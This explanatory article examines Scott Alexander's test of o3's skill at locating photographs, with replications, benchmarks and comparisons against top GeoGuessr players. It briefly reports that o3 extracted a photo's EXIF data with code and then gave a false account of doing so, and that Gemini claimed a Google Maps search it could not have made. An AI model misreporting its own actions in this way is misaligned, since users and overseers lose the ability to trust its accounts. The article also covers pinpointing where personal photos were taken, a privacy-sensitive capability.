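# Scott Alexander's "Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius": what o3's photo-location test showed about superhuman inference

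## What did Scott Alexander test, and what did o3 get right?

On 2 May 2025 Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. The essay describes how he showed six pictures to o3, an AI model from OpenAI, and asked where each one came from. This task is called geolocation. Investigators do it for a living, and other people do it for fun in GeoGuessr, an online game that the Swedish developer Anton Wallén released in 2013. Players see a scene from Google Street View, a collection of street-level panoramas that Google has photographed mostly from cars, and score more points the closer they guess to the true location.

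OpenAI released o3 in mid-April 2025. It is a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and answers in text. It is also a reasoning model, so it writes out working text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This text may not show what produced the answer. TechSpot reported in April that o3 can crop, rotate and zoom in on a photograph while it reasons. In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes watching it spend almost seven minutes on a single street scene and make 25 crops.

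Alexander ran his test to see whether a superior intelligence could do things that look impossible to everyone else.

### Piper's beach and the suspicion of cheating

A report by Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, prompted Alexander's test. She had given o3 a photograph of her son on a beach, with sand, waves, a grey sky and a kite, and o3 had correctly identified the place as Marina State Beach on Monterey Bay, California. Other users had already noticed the skill, and PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) had collected their examples by 18 April, within days of o3's release. Piper's example became the famous one because her picture seemed to contain almost no clues to the location.

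She described it again that June in an article for Vox, which Kritik Bakis republished as *AI can now stalk you with just a single vacation photo* (2025). She thought the photograph contained too little information to find the beach, but surfers told her that the wave pattern, slope, sand and sky all narrow the choice. She also mentioned that ChatGPT, the service through which people use o3, "doesn't always get it on the first try".

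Many who saw the original report assumed there was a trick. The image file might have contained GPS coordinates in its EXIF metadata, which a camera or phone stores with a picture. Or o3 might have remembered from earlier conversations where Piper lived, or worked out her location from her IP address.

These suspicions were reasonable, and most of them came up in Willison's own trials. He had to switch off ChatGPT's memory because o3 was drawing on his previous chats. A reader told him that o3 had run code to extract a photo's EXIF data and then given a false account of doing so, although the code was visible in its chain of thought. Willison's main test photo showed a street near his home in El Granada, California. o3 guessed Cambria, about 200 miles away, and offered El Granada as its second choice. He took the wrong first guess as a sign that o3 wasn't cheating, but then discovered that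 ChatGPT had been giving it his approximate location. He got better evidence from two photos of places thousands of miles from him, in rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires. He removed their metadata by taking screenshots, and o3 still gave convincing answers.

To remove any metadata, Alexander took a screenshot of every picture, pasted it into MSPaint, and saved it as a new file. He also flipped every picture left to right to make it harder to match against Street View. Only the first picture came from Street View. The rest were old photographs of his own that had never been online, so o3 could not have seen them in training or found them by searching. Only one picture showed a place within a thousand miles of where he was, so his IP address was nearly useless as a clue. Since Alexander lives in the San Francisco Bay Area, that picture must be the one of a dorm room in northern California. o3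 guessed that the room was in Ohio.

Chat memory is the only source of outside clues that Alexander did not fully rule out. He wrote that he had never given o3 any reason to think he had been to Nepal, the setting of his most striking picture. But he did not mention switching the memory off, and he conceded that he could not prove that separate chat windows share no information. With each picture, he sent o3 a long set of instructions that Piper had written for this task.

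### The six pictures

Alexander tested o3 on five pictures and a bonus sixth. The six pictures come from five photographs, because the patch of lawn is cropped from the picture of the house. The 110 miles in the first row below is Alexander's figure. The other distances are straight-line distances calculated from the places' coordinates.

| Picture | True place | o3's first answer | Miles off |
|---|---|---|---|
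| Featureless plain | West of Amistad, New Mexico | Llano Estacado, then a point west of Muleshoe, Texas | 110 |
| Rocks and an invented flag | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep | Under 2 |
| Dorm room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, as a typical example | About 2,100 |
| Patch of lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest of the United States | About 1,900 |
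| Brown water | Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | Ganges near Varanasi, India | About 1,100 |
| Whole house | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota | About 520 |

Alexander had to search Street View for a plain as empty as the first one. o3 answered the Llano Estacado, which he describes as a region of roughly 300 by 100 miles that includes the true spot. It picked the point near Muleshoe only when he asked it to be more specific. He was impressed but also dissatisfied, because o3 seemed to jump to the region on very little evidence. Asked to explain its answer, o3 cited the type of grass, the color of the sky and the scarcity of plains that flat. It had also estimated the elevation at 1,000 to 1,300 meters, close to Amistad's 1,363.

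That answer unsettled him enough that he switched from Street View to his own photos. Years earlier, while trekking in Nepal, he had climbed Kala Pattar, a viewpoint above the settlement of Gorak Shep, at an altitude of about 18,000 feet. There he planted the flag of an imaginary country from a simulation game he played with about a dozen others. The photo shows the flag among loose rocks. He chose it because it had no vegetation or sky, the two things that had helped o3 locate the plain. o3 answered "Nepal, just north-east of Gorak Shep, ±8 km".

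Alexander called this exactly right. In *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, a follow-up post of 8 May, he added the coordinates o3 had given, 28.00° N, 86.85° E. He said he no longer knew exactly where he had stood, only that it was on the trail between Gorak Shep and Kala Pattar. The coordinates are two to three kilometers from that trail, well inside the margin o3 had stated. Several readers thought the flag had given the place away, but their objection is about how o3 reached the answer, not whether the answer was accurate.

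o3 did much worse indoors. Alexander gave it a photo of a dorm room that belonged to a friend's girlfriend at Sonoma State University in Rohnert Park, California, and o3 could say only that the room was on a large public campus in the United States. It named a tower at Ohio State as a typical example but said this was not a precise claim. It did date the photo to between about 2000 and 2007, citing the laptop, the clutter and the grainy image. Alexander had taken it around 2005.

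o3 failed to locate the lawn. It guessed the Pacific Northwest first, then England and Wisconsin. Perhaps nobody could have done better. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten identified the grass in the same cropped photo as perennial ryegrass, mown now and then, never watered, with no sign of dogs or children. None of these details locates the lawn, because people sow that species nearly everywhere outside the tropics.

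For the brown rectangle, a close crop of river water, o3 chose the Ganges about five kilometers upstream of Varanasi. It gave the lower Mississippi about 15 percent, and the Huang He and the Mekong about 10 percent each, so the correct river, the Mekong, came fourth. In its chain of thought, o3 ranked the Mekong low because upstream dams now trap the silt and the lower river has recently turned from brown towards aquamarine. Alexander's photograph was from 2008, so he ran the prompt again in a new window with the year added. This time o3 ranked the Mekong first, although it placed the spot near Phnom Penh, Cambodia.

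The essay gives that last error as over a thousand miles, but Chiang Saen and Phnom Penh are only about 1,100 kilometers (680 miles) apart in a straight line. Alexander may have been thinking of the distance along the river. The University of New Hampshire's *Mekong Basin* puts the gauge at Chiang Saen 2,077 kilometers from the river's outlet, and the university's figures for the gauge at Mukdahan, further downstream, imply that the river runs about 1,270 kilometers from Chiang Saen to the Laotian town of Pakse. Phnom Penh is another 407 kilometers from Pakse in a straight line, according to Travel and Time's *Distance from Pakse to Phnom Penh*, so the whole distance by river is at least 1,040 miles. But every other distance in the essay seems to be a straight line, and measured that way, the essay's figure is about 50% too high.

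The house was supposed to be the easy one, and Alexander wondered whether the extra detail in the picture would let o3 find the street and number. o3 chose the area of West 66th Street in Richfield, a suburb of Minneapolis, which was in the wrong state. It had come closer with a photo of an empty plain. But when Alexander looked up West 66th Street, he found it uncannily like his old neighborhood, so o3 had recognized the kind of suburb. It put 70 percent on the Minneapolis–St Paul area, 20 percent on Wisconsin and about 10 percent on Michigan and Ontario together. The 70 percent looks overconfident in hindsight, but one house cannot show whether o3's percentages are any good, because a forecaster who says 70 percent should be wrong three times in ten.

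### How much six pictures can carry

o3 got one location exactly right, identified the correct region for another, and missed the other four. Two of the misses deserve partial credit, the dorm room for the date and the river because the correct answer was on o3's list of guesses. How good this result is depends on the scoring, and Alexander set no rule in advance. o3 named the right country for five of the six photos, placing the plain, the dorm room, the lawn and the house in the United States and the rocks in Nepal. But that count probably overstates its skill, because the United States is a natural default for a picture from an American user. Only one guess was within 25 kilometers, though that standard gives no credit for identifying the right region, as o3 did with the Llano Estacado.

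A later test for the investigative group Bellingcat handled this better. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, gave each model 52 previously unpublished photographs, required a single set of coordinates for each, and scored its distance from the true location in two ways. One was GeoGuessr's own formula, which rewards finding the general area. The other was a logarithmic scale on which reducing an error from 5 kilometers to 500 meters earns as much as reducing it from 500 kilometers to 50. Under either rule, o3 would have had to name a point, because a region the size of the Llano Estacado would not have counted as an answer.

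Alexander also picked the pictures by hand, calling the set "increasingly impossible", and he chose some of them in reaction to o3's earlier guesses. He moved from the plain to the bare rocks, for example, because o3 had done too well on the plain. This is a sensible way to look for the limits of an ability, but it doesn't measure how often the ability works. The median error over his six pictures was roughly 800 miles (1,300 kilometers), meaning that half of the guesses were closer than that and half were farther off. Sean Goedecke's *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* (2026) reports a much lower median error of 102 kilometers for o3 with the same long prompt on 200 images, mostly ordinary outdoor scenes from public collections. Some of those images may have been in o3's training data, unlike Alexander's private photographs, but most of the gap surely comes from the choice of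 pictures, since Alexander's set included one that was only a brown rectangle.

Each picture got essentially one run. The same model can answer differently when asked again, so a single answer can't separate skill from luck. For the river picture, o3 ranked the Mekong fourth in the first run and first in the second, which added the year. With one run of each, we can't tell whether the year or chance caused the change, though the year is more likely given what o3 had written about the dams. Ten runs with the year and ten without would have shown which it was.

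A reader using the pseudonym Disordered Fermion ran the closest replication, and Alexander published the results in his follow-up. The reader used Alexander's prompt, stripped the metadata with the same drawing program, and gave o3 ten photos, each in a separate session. Four guesses were within about three kilometers, two of them after a further question. The other six were off by 230 to 10,500 kilometers, and the worst placed a photo of central Illinois in Japan. So o3's mix of very accurate and very inaccurate guesses was not limited to Alexander's own photos.

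The test also lacks human guesses for comparison. Alexander invited readers to try the pictures before scrolling down but did not collect their answers, and his sense of what a person could do with the rocks or the plain rests on his own intuition as an untrained player. Another commenter on the essay suggested a cleaner experiment for pictures with almost nothing in them. It would show o3 two tiny patches of river, one from China and one from Wisconsin, ask which is which, and repeat this dozens or hundreds of times to test whether the score beats chance. Repetition would detect a slight skill that a single guess at one brown rectangle would miss.

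Alexander concluded that Piper's experience was "neither cheating nor coincidence" and that the AI "really is great". He also noted that o3 had only narrowly beaten the GeoGuessr player Sam Patterson. His pictures cannot show that o3 had no improper help with Piper's beach, because he never reran her photograph under his own precautions. They do show that o3 could produce an answer of that kind without such help. Nearly all of the evidence for this comes from the picture of rocks in Nepal, with some support from the plain. One picture would be weak evidence alone, but o3's results on Willison's photographs from Madagascar and Buenos Aires support the same conclusion, as do its results on Goedecke's 200 images. Goedecke checked those images and found no EXIF data. With his simplest prompt, o3 came within 25 kilometers on 58 of them, which neither coincidence nor hidden metadata explains.

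## How did o3 do it?

Alexander used screenshots of his own pictures, which removed the metadata. Sam Patterson, the GeoGuessr player whom o3 narrowly beat, planted false metadata for o3 to find.

### Hidden data

Patterson wrote false GPS coordinates into the EXIF tags of his images. Willison (2025), in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, reports that Patterson even reminded o3 to read the tags with Python. o3 read the tags but rejected the coordinates. Its response placed the coordinates in suburban Bangkok and the photo in Andean coffee country, and gave spoofed or outdated GPS data as the likely explanation.

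Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* quotes Patterson's conclusion that o3's performance comes from "visual reasoning and on-the-fly web sleuthing". His test with false location tags doesn't quite show this. Any model that can tell Thailand from the Andes can dismiss a false tag because it contradicts the picture, but o3 would have had no reason to ignore a true one. Showing that o3 can manage without tags requires removing them, as Alexander and Willison had both done.

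o3 did use "web sleuthing" in two of the five rounds of Patterson's match. Patterson thought the search had probably mattered in the Austrian round, because o3 found a website that named the town, but less in the Irish one. When readers objected, he repeated both rounds with search turned off and got nearly identical guesses. Search could at most have helped o3 compare Alexander's private photos with pictures of likely places.

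That leaves ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, which Willison had found could reveal a user's location. Google's Gemini had the same problem, citing Willison's "current location context" when he showed it his El Granada photo. But a leak of Alexander's home location would have biased o3 toward California, not Nepal.

### Familiar places

The ten photos from Disordered Fermion's replication, listed on Astral Codex Ten, suggest which kinds of place o3 recognizes:

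| True place | o3's guess | Kilometers off |
|---|---|---|
| Resort on the Gulf of Papagayo, Costa Rica | The same resort, after a second question | 0 |
| Fort Frederick State Park, Maryland | The same park | 0 |
| Jerusalem | Valley of the Cross, Jerusalem, after a second question | Under 1 |
| Ford Piquette plant, Detroit | Packard building, Detroit | 3 |
| Gatlinburg, Tennessee | Atlanta, Georgia | 230 |
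| Spruce Knob, West Virginia | Mount Rogers, Virginia | 280 |
| College Park, Maryland | Lansing, Michigan | 760 |
| Six Flags, New Jersey | Southern California | 3,800 |
| Buffalo, New York | South Wales | 5,500 |
| Central Illinois | Honshu, Japan | 10,500 |

The median error is about 255 kilometers, but three of the guesses are off by more than 3,000.

Fermion concluded that o3 was very accurate at tourist destinations, where people take a lot of pictures. After looking through many other readers' tests, Alexander called this the most insightful rule of thumb he had found. Piper's beach and his own Nepalese trail are touristy, while his old house in Michigan and the Siberian streets tested by a reader named Vadim are not. Vadim used photos that had never been online, and o3 recognized Russia when it saw a Russian inscription or a flag. Without one, it sometimes got the country wrong, and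 even when it got the country right it was usually off by thousands of kilometers.

Another reader, Torches Together, gave o3 a photo of a badly lit French town square, and o3 found the exact location after more than 15 minutes. The reader then tried a mountain landscape in Kyrgyzstan with plenty of rock and foliage to analyze. o3 guessed Colorado, roughly 11,000 kilometers away. On a second try it suggested Australia, Europe, New Zealand and Argentina, but nowhere in Central Asia. Torches Together wondered whether the training data had 100 times as many pictures of Colorado as of Kyrgyz mountains.

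Bayesian inference, the standard rule for combining new evidence with prior expectations, shows why such an imbalance would matter:

P(place | cues) ∝ P(cues | place) × P(place)

The left side is the probability that a photo comes from a certain place, given the cues in it. P(cues | place) measures how well the cues fit the place. P(place), the prior, is the probability that a photo comes from there before looking at it, and depends on how often people photograph the place.

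Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people take 100 times as many photos in Colorado as in Kyrgyzstan, and that the cues in one photo fit Kyrgyzstan 10 times better. The odds are then 100 × 1/10, or 10 to 1 in favor of Colorado. A sensible guesser answers Colorado and is right about ten times out of eleven. But a tester who seeks out obscure places will mostly see the cases where that guess is wrong.

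This describes o3's pattern of answers and doesn't assume that o3 multiplies probabilities internally. A shortage of photos could also hurt in a simpler way, because a model that has seen few photos of Kyrgyz mountains may not know what they look like. It would then misjudge how well the cues fit as well as how likely the place is. o3's second list is slight evidence for this, since it still included nowhere in Central Asia after Colorado had been ruled out.

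The tourist rule also has exceptions. Gatlinburg is a resort town and Six Flags is an amusement park, yet o3 missed both. It also mistook a park in Rome for one in Barcelona, even though Rome is heavily photographed. Having many photos of a place doesn't help much unless the place also looks distinctive, and an amusement park looks much the same on either coast of the United States.

### The flag in the rocks

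The Nepal picture set off the longest argument among the readers, and that argument depends on the same two quantities. A commenter called Rappatoni objected that the photo showed a made-up flag and a trodden path behind it as well as rocks. Everest Base Camp is about 3.3 kilometers north-east of Gorak Shep, and Rappatoni thought anyone picturing a person planting a flag on the Tibetan Plateau would think of Everest first. On this view, o3 had made an educated guess about tourists and needed to know very little about rocks.

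Alexander doubted it, though he conceded that o3's coordinates were closer to the base camp than to the trail where he had stood. But o3 had given them only to a hundredth of a degree, about a kilometer, and in its chain of thought it had discussed the base camp trail, which passes through Gorak Shep. He found that more impressive than a plain answer of "Everest Base Camp."

Alexander then tried similarly vague pictures of mountains far from Everest. o3 correctly placed one on the upper slopes of Mount Fuji. It mistook another, from Mount Olympus in Greece, for a limestone trail in the Midwestern United States, and its next four guesses were also wrong. With the uncropped photo, its first guess was Mont Ventoux in France and its third was Olympus. He thought this fitted the tourist rule, because Fuji and Everest draw more tourists than Olympus.

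Rappatoni's objection seems to me half right — or rather, it explains half of the guess.

This explanation takes the Tibetan Plateau as given, but o3 first had to work out from the rocks that it was looking at high Asian mountains. After that, the flag and the path would have made the Everest trail an easy guess. Running the picture again with the flag cropped out would have shown how much o3 relied on it.

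### Piper's prompt

Alexander accepted Piper's report that her long prompt markedly improved o3's performance. According to Goedecke, she built up the prompt by asking o3 how it could have avoided its mistakes and adding the answers.

The prompt, which Alexander printed in full in Astral Codex Ten, opens with a list of o3's weaknesses, such as settling on one region too early and hallucinating that it has checked satellite images. o3 must first list up to ten observations without interpreting them, then reason separately about climate, landforms, buildings, culture and light. It has to distinguish planted from wild vegetation, because only the wild plants are good evidence of the region. Next it lists five candidates, with the first and fifth at least 160 kilometers apart, picks the most likely one, and states what would disprove it. It may then search the web if the user gives permission.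 Before naming a point and a margin of error, it must argue for a neighboring region against its own first guess.

The prompt ends with trigonometry. If an object of height H casts a shadow of length S, the sun's elevation is θ ≈ arctan(H/S), and the latitude is about 90° − θ plus the solar declination, which is the latitude where the sun is directly overhead that day. A two-meter pole with a two-meter shadow gives θ = 45°, or a latitude of 45° north at an equinox. But the formula works only at local noon, a condition missing from the prompt. Earlier or later in the day the sun is lower, so the formula puts a northern place too far north.

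To test whether Piper's prompt helped, Goedecke ran o3 on his 200 images twice, once with a basic prompt and once with Piper's. The images came from Wikimedia Commons, Geograph Britain and Ireland, and iNaturalist. He also ran two newer OpenAI models with the basic prompt.

| Model and prompt | Median error (km) | Within 25 km | Within 100 km | Within 500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, basic | 83.2 | 58 | 109 | 176 |
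| o3, Piper's | 102.3 | 59 | 99 | 172 |
| GPT-5.4, basic | 163.3 | 26 | 74 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5, basic | 156.5 | 39 | 77 | 161 |

Piper's prompt did not visibly help. Goedecke thinks people credited it because o3 was already good at the task, and because models readily agree that a change to the prompt has helped. The test cost him about $15 and took six hours of distracted work.

The table doesn't show that the prompt did harm, though. The two o3 runs differ most at 100 kilometers, by ten images. If the runs were independent samples, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. That estimate is rough because both runs used the same images, and Goedecke reports no significance test. The prompt could also have had a modest benefit that random variation obscured. His images were mostly ordinary roads and landscapes, so the prompt might still help with a nearly empty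 picture. It might also help when a user is there to approve the search step.

Other tests have also done without elaborate instructions. GeoBench, a public leaderboard for AI geolocation, uses a basic prompt that encourages models to look for visual clues, according to the research group Epoch AI.

### Special training

The bottom half of Goedecke's table is harder to explain, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are newer than o3 but placed far fewer images within 25 kilometers. A commenter on Hacker News objected that the images were public and might have been in the models' training data. Goedecke replied that the models would then have scored better, and that comparing them would still be useful. His second point is stronger, since o3 is unlikely to have been trained on more public photos than its successors. Bellingcat avoided the problem in a re-test of 24 models by dropping five photos that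 had appeared in an earlier article. It also found GPT-5 "a considerable downgrade", according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network.

So o3 may have had some training that later models lacked. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist, had suggested something similar in reply to Alexander's essay. OpenAI trains its reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answers, and checking a location only takes a distance calculation. Kang argued that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on nearly every such task its staff could think of, including locating photos. Alexander found this plausible and added that o3's result might then show that an AI trained at GeoGuessr is good at GeoGuessr, rather than showing general intelligence.

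But he also saw evidence against this explanation. On DeepGuessr, another benchmark, OpenAI's older o1 came first, with Gemini and o3 close behind. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are not reasoning models, were almost as good. Alexander expected that they had received less of this later training, probably too little to include GeoGuessr. If special training were the main source of the skill, o3 should have been well ahead of them.

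A LessWrong user called faul_sname looked for signs that OpenAI had trained o3 to work out where and when photos were taken. The user gave o3 five landscape photos, each with only the words "This picture was taken". In three trials, o3 treated this as a request to work out the place and time, which faul_sname took as a sign of such training.

The replies weakened that conclusion. Another user got the same three out of five with the same photos, but none out of five with the words "Here is a picture". People usually follow "This picture was taken" with a place or a date, so a model that has simply learned how people write would do the same. GPT-4o mini, which is less likely to have been specially trained, also did so. faul_sname then ran 175 trials with seven prompts on o4-mini, a smaller relative of o3, and confirmed that the wording made a large difference. faul_sname also suggested that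 o3 might have been trying to write a caption.

All this points to pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and images. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten noted that the web is full of photos with nearby text that names the place. That would explain the tourist rule and the strong scores of models that nobody suspects of special training, but not o3's lead over its successors. Extra training on geolocation could explain that lead, or newer models may be reluctant to pinpoint people's photos. faul_sname saw signs of this reluctance even in 2025, when the reasoning text often included discussion of whether to withhold identifying information. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what it trained o3 on.

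### Are o3's explanations true?

o3 gave reasons for its guesses, and it would be convenient to take them at face value. For Piper's beach it listed tan sand, medium surf, a sparse foredune, an American-style kite and frequent winter cloud. These details fit a great many beaches. Alexander had the same complaint about the plain in New Mexico. He asked whether the Llano Estacado could really be the only featureless plain without red soil, black soil or some other distinctive feature.

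Patterson was more trusting. He saw o3 crop images needlessly and get distracted by advertising, but he thought most of what it wrote about signs and road lines was accurate, or close enough to support its guess. Willison's transcript gives more reason for doubt. In it, o3 first writes that it can't see images and will rely on metadata, then describes the house and the picket fence.

The best evidence on this question comes from *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026). Three GeoGuessr experts from the Champion Division, the top 0.01 percent of players, wrote 800 explanations of how they would locate 500 Street View scenes. One of them, 2025 world champion Radu Casapu, says in Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* that he starts with roads and electricity poles, which tend to be the same throughout a country, before turning to vegetation,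 landscape and architecture.

The researchers asked nine vision-language models to explain their own guesses and measured how well the explanations matched the experts'. Precision is the share of the model's points that agree with the expert's, and recall is the share of the expert's points that the model also made. If a model lists only one clue, and it is one of the expert's eight, the model has high precision and low recall. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are. Another language model graded the explanations and gave partial credit for similar points.

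The experts' explanations scored 56.7 on average against one another, and those of the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 43.7. A language model that knew the location but never saw the picture scored 18.1 by inventing plausible clues, and the small open-weight models did only slightly better, scoring between 22 and 29. The larger commercial models were clearly using the picture. But GPT-4.1 gave the best explanations and was the worst of the five commercial models at naming the country, so explaining a location well and finding it seem to be partly separate skills.

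Talreja and colleagues also examined the weak explanations and found that the models often stated a conclusion at once, then used the remaining steps to justify it. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a roadside post in the Czech Republic distinctively German. In another case it correctly identified the country as Ukraine, but said it had confirmed the village by searching Google Maps, although it had no access to tools. In her prompt, Piper warns o3 about the same habit.

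The models also missed small details that the experts relied on, such as distant snow poles and dashed road lines, perhaps because the models process images at reduced resolution. Willison had suspected that o3 does this, which would explain why zooming in helps.

These results apply to o3 only indirectly, because the researchers didn't test it. They also scored explanations that the models wrote on request, while o3 writes its chain of thought before answering. And a low score doesn't prove that an explanation is false, since two people can locate the same scene from different clues, and even the experts agreed with one another only moderately.

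Still, a model can use cues it never mentions. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that o3's talk of silt in the Mekong was mostly made up, and that the real cue was some statistical pattern in the pixels. Another quoted research from Dartmouth Health in which AI models "predicted" from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer. The models had used cues such as differences between X-ray machines.

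Editing the pictures would be a better test of how o3 located them than reading its explanations. If o3's explanation cites the grass as the clue that identified the plain, someone could change the grass and see whether the answer changes.

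## Is AI better than the best human players?

Two studies from 2026 gave AI models and top players the same Street View scenes, and the best players were still narrowly ahead in both. On ordinary photographs AI is probably ahead, but the main evidence for this compares models and players on different pictures. To be superhuman, a model would have to beat the best human experts at the same task under comparable conditions, which no test so far has quite provided.

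### Patterson's match

The argument began in April 2025, when Sam Patterson narrowly lost to o3. Patterson had a rating of 1188, placing him in GeoGuessr's Master Division, just short of the Champion Division. According to Willison, o3 made the better guess in only two of the five rounds, but won those two by enough to finish ahead. In Patterson's account, quoted by Slashdot, o3 identified all five countries and twice guessed within a few hundred meters of the location. After about 20 rounds of testing, Patterson judged o3 to be at least as good as a Master I player. He reported making most of his guesses in under two minutes, while o3 often took more than four.

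Five rounds are too few to rank two players this close. Patterson also let other people try the same images, and a few of them beat o3's score. On this evidence, o3 was about as good as a very strong human player.

Alexander learned of the match after writing his Astral Codex Ten essay and responded to it at the end. He had tried Patterson's images and found them much too easy. With no training, he could often get within 10 to 50 miles, and about half of the scenes had signs with place names, including one that welcomed visitors to Puerto Parra. When both players recognize the town, the winner is whoever happens to click closer to the exact spot. He noted that Patterson had not used Piper's prompt, and he doubted that any human could place Piper's beach or his own pile of rocks.

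The complaint about easy images is fair, since a match on easy images could not have revealed a large lead, but it is not evidence that o3 had one. The missing prompt probably made little difference, since Goedecke later found no visible benefit from it on 200 images. Alexander was guessing about what skilled players could do with the beach and rock photos, because he had not asked any to try.

### Rainbolt and the professionals

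Commenter Alex Zavoluk thought Alexander was underrating people and told him to watch Trevor Rainbolt, a GeoGuessr player famous for his YouTube videos. Zavoluk said Rainbolt can make five guesses in a row as good as o3's guess about the rocks, taking a few seconds for each, while talking about something else. In his follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander linked to clips of Rainbolt locating pictures that seem impossible to place, including one that shows only blue.

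We don't know how many failed guesses those clips leave out. In one clip, Rainbolt says he basically got lucky and that the guess will look like cheating to anyone who sees it out of context. In another, he seems to be using a real skill but says he could never explain it. Someone who plays thousands of rounds and posts the best ones will have some astonishing successes. Piper's beach photo has the same weakness as evidence for o3, since it became famous because o3 got it right.

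Rainbolt's skill may also depend on Street View. Alexander notes that much of Rainbolt's method concerns road markings, bollards, utility poles and even which Google car covered which region on which day. Patterson gave Willison (2025) more examples. In Senegal, Montenegro and Albania, Google's software joined the images badly and left large rifts in the sky. Street View also shows smoke from forest fires in parts of Russia and thick fog on one road in Turkey. A patch of sky in Street View can thus contain a clue that a phone photo of the same sky would lack. Patterson has also made hundreds of flashcards to memorize details such as road lines, power poles and license plates. None of this knowledge would help much with a photo of a pile of rocks beside a trail in Nepal.

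GeoBench, the public leaderboard, offered a better comparison than clips. When Alexander looked at it in May 2025, AI models were about equal to human professionals, and Google's Gemini was ahead of o3. Which group scored higher depended on whether one used the median or the mean.

The choice between mean and median error matters because a few guesses on the wrong continent can greatly raise the mean while barely changing the median. On Disordered Fermion's ten photos, for example, o3 had a median error of about 255 kilometers and a mean error of about 2,100. Such guesses distort the mean more when the sample is small. Epoch AI's *GeoBench* reports that the leaderboard uses five maps made by the GeoGuessr community, including one of ordinary user photos. On the main map, most models had 100 images to place, but some of the expensive ones had as few as 20.

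### What a GeoGuessr score measures

GeoGuessr does not publish its scoring rule, but players and researchers have worked it out from the game. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, give it for the world map as:

S(d) = 5000 × exp(−10d / 14,917)

S is the score for the round, and d is the distance in kilometers between the guess and the true location. The diagonal of the smallest latitude–longitude rectangle that contains the map is 14,917 kilometers.

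o3's guess for the featureless plain was 110 miles off, or 177 kilometers. The exponent is then −1,770 / 14,917, or about −0.119, and the guess earns 5,000 × 0.888, or about 4,440 points. Even the guess that put Alexander's Michigan house in Minnesota, 520 miles away, would earn about 2,850.

The score mostly measures whether a player has found the right region, because it hardly changes close to the target. A guess 5 kilometers off earns 4,983 points, and one 500 meters off earns only 15 more. This supports Alexander's complaint about Patterson's images. If Patterson was within 10 to 50 miles of the right place, he would have scored between about 4,740 and 4,950 on those rounds, and a perfect player could have beaten him by at most about 260 points a round.

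### The same scenes for players and models

Talreja and colleagues compared the explanations of models and experts, and also recorded how often each named the right country. Radu Casapu was right on 97.3 percent of scenes, and the other two experts on 96.7 and 90.0 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at 91.2 percent, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 90.4 and GPT-5 at 88.4. So the best model did slightly better than one Champion Division player and clearly worse than two others.

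The experts' percentages appear to cover only the 150 scenes that all three worked on, while the models' cover all 500. If the shared scenes were no easier than the rest, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the six points between Casapu and Gemini. Talreja and colleagues conclude that "humans still reign supreme", but they call the difference small and think it probably depends on the setup. Naming the country is also an easy standard, since a guess in Brazil can be 2,000 kilometers off and still count as correct.

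Casapu told Georgia Tech in July 2026 that perhaps only a handful of players could still beat some of the top models, and that soon there might be none. He thought a well-trained model would be a harder opponent than a person because even the best players make mistakes.

In September a player called Szabolcs Attila, or "Debre", succeeded Casapu as world champion in Berlin, as Catil (2026), in *Geoguessr-Weltmeisterschaft in Berlin*, reports.

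Mao and colleagues tested 23 models on 42 rounds from the 2023 and 2024 world championship finals. The models used an offline copy of Street View, where they could turn, zoom and move along the road before answering. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, while the better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770. A single guess would score 4,352 if it were 207 kilometers off and 4,770 if it were 70 kilometers off.

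Public broadcasts had already shown these rounds, so they might have been in the models' training data. Mao and colleagues found no sign that this helped the models. They also chose 80 new locations, and 19 of the 23 models scored higher on those than on the championship rounds.

The human average is slightly inflated because it uses the better of two finalists' guesses in each round, so a bad miss by one doesn't count if the other did well. The study also leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Mythos models, OpenAI's GPT-6 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it can't show whether players are still ahead of those.

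### Ordinary photographs

The strongest result for AI comes from Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). The company gave models 6,000 geotagged Flickr photos from across the continents, after removing pictures that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups. The models could not see the location tags, search the web or use any other tools. Anthropic's own Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 did best, with median errors of 37.0 and 47.2 kilometers. A further experiment with images from after the models' training data ended gave similar results, so the models are unlikely to have simply memorized the photos.

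Anthropic compared the models with Champion Division players, whose median error in GeoGuessr duels was 151 kilometers, and concluded that the best models were "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". The players' figure comes from 2024 research on PIGEON, an earlier AI system built for the game, and those players weren't tested on the Flickr photos.

The three comparisons with top players differ in almost every condition:

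| | Talreja and colleagues | Mao and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures for the models | 500 Street View scenes | 42 championship rounds | 6,000 Flickr photos |
| Pictures for the players | Street View scenes from the same set | The same 42 rounds | Street View duels |
| Players | Three from the Champion Division | Better of two finalists per round | Champion Division |
| Players' aids | Sometimes a compass | Interactive map | Panning and moving |
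| Models' aids | None | Turning, zooming and moving, but no map | None |
| Measure | Correct country | Mean score | Median error |
| Players' result | 90.0–97.3% | 4,770 points | 151 km |
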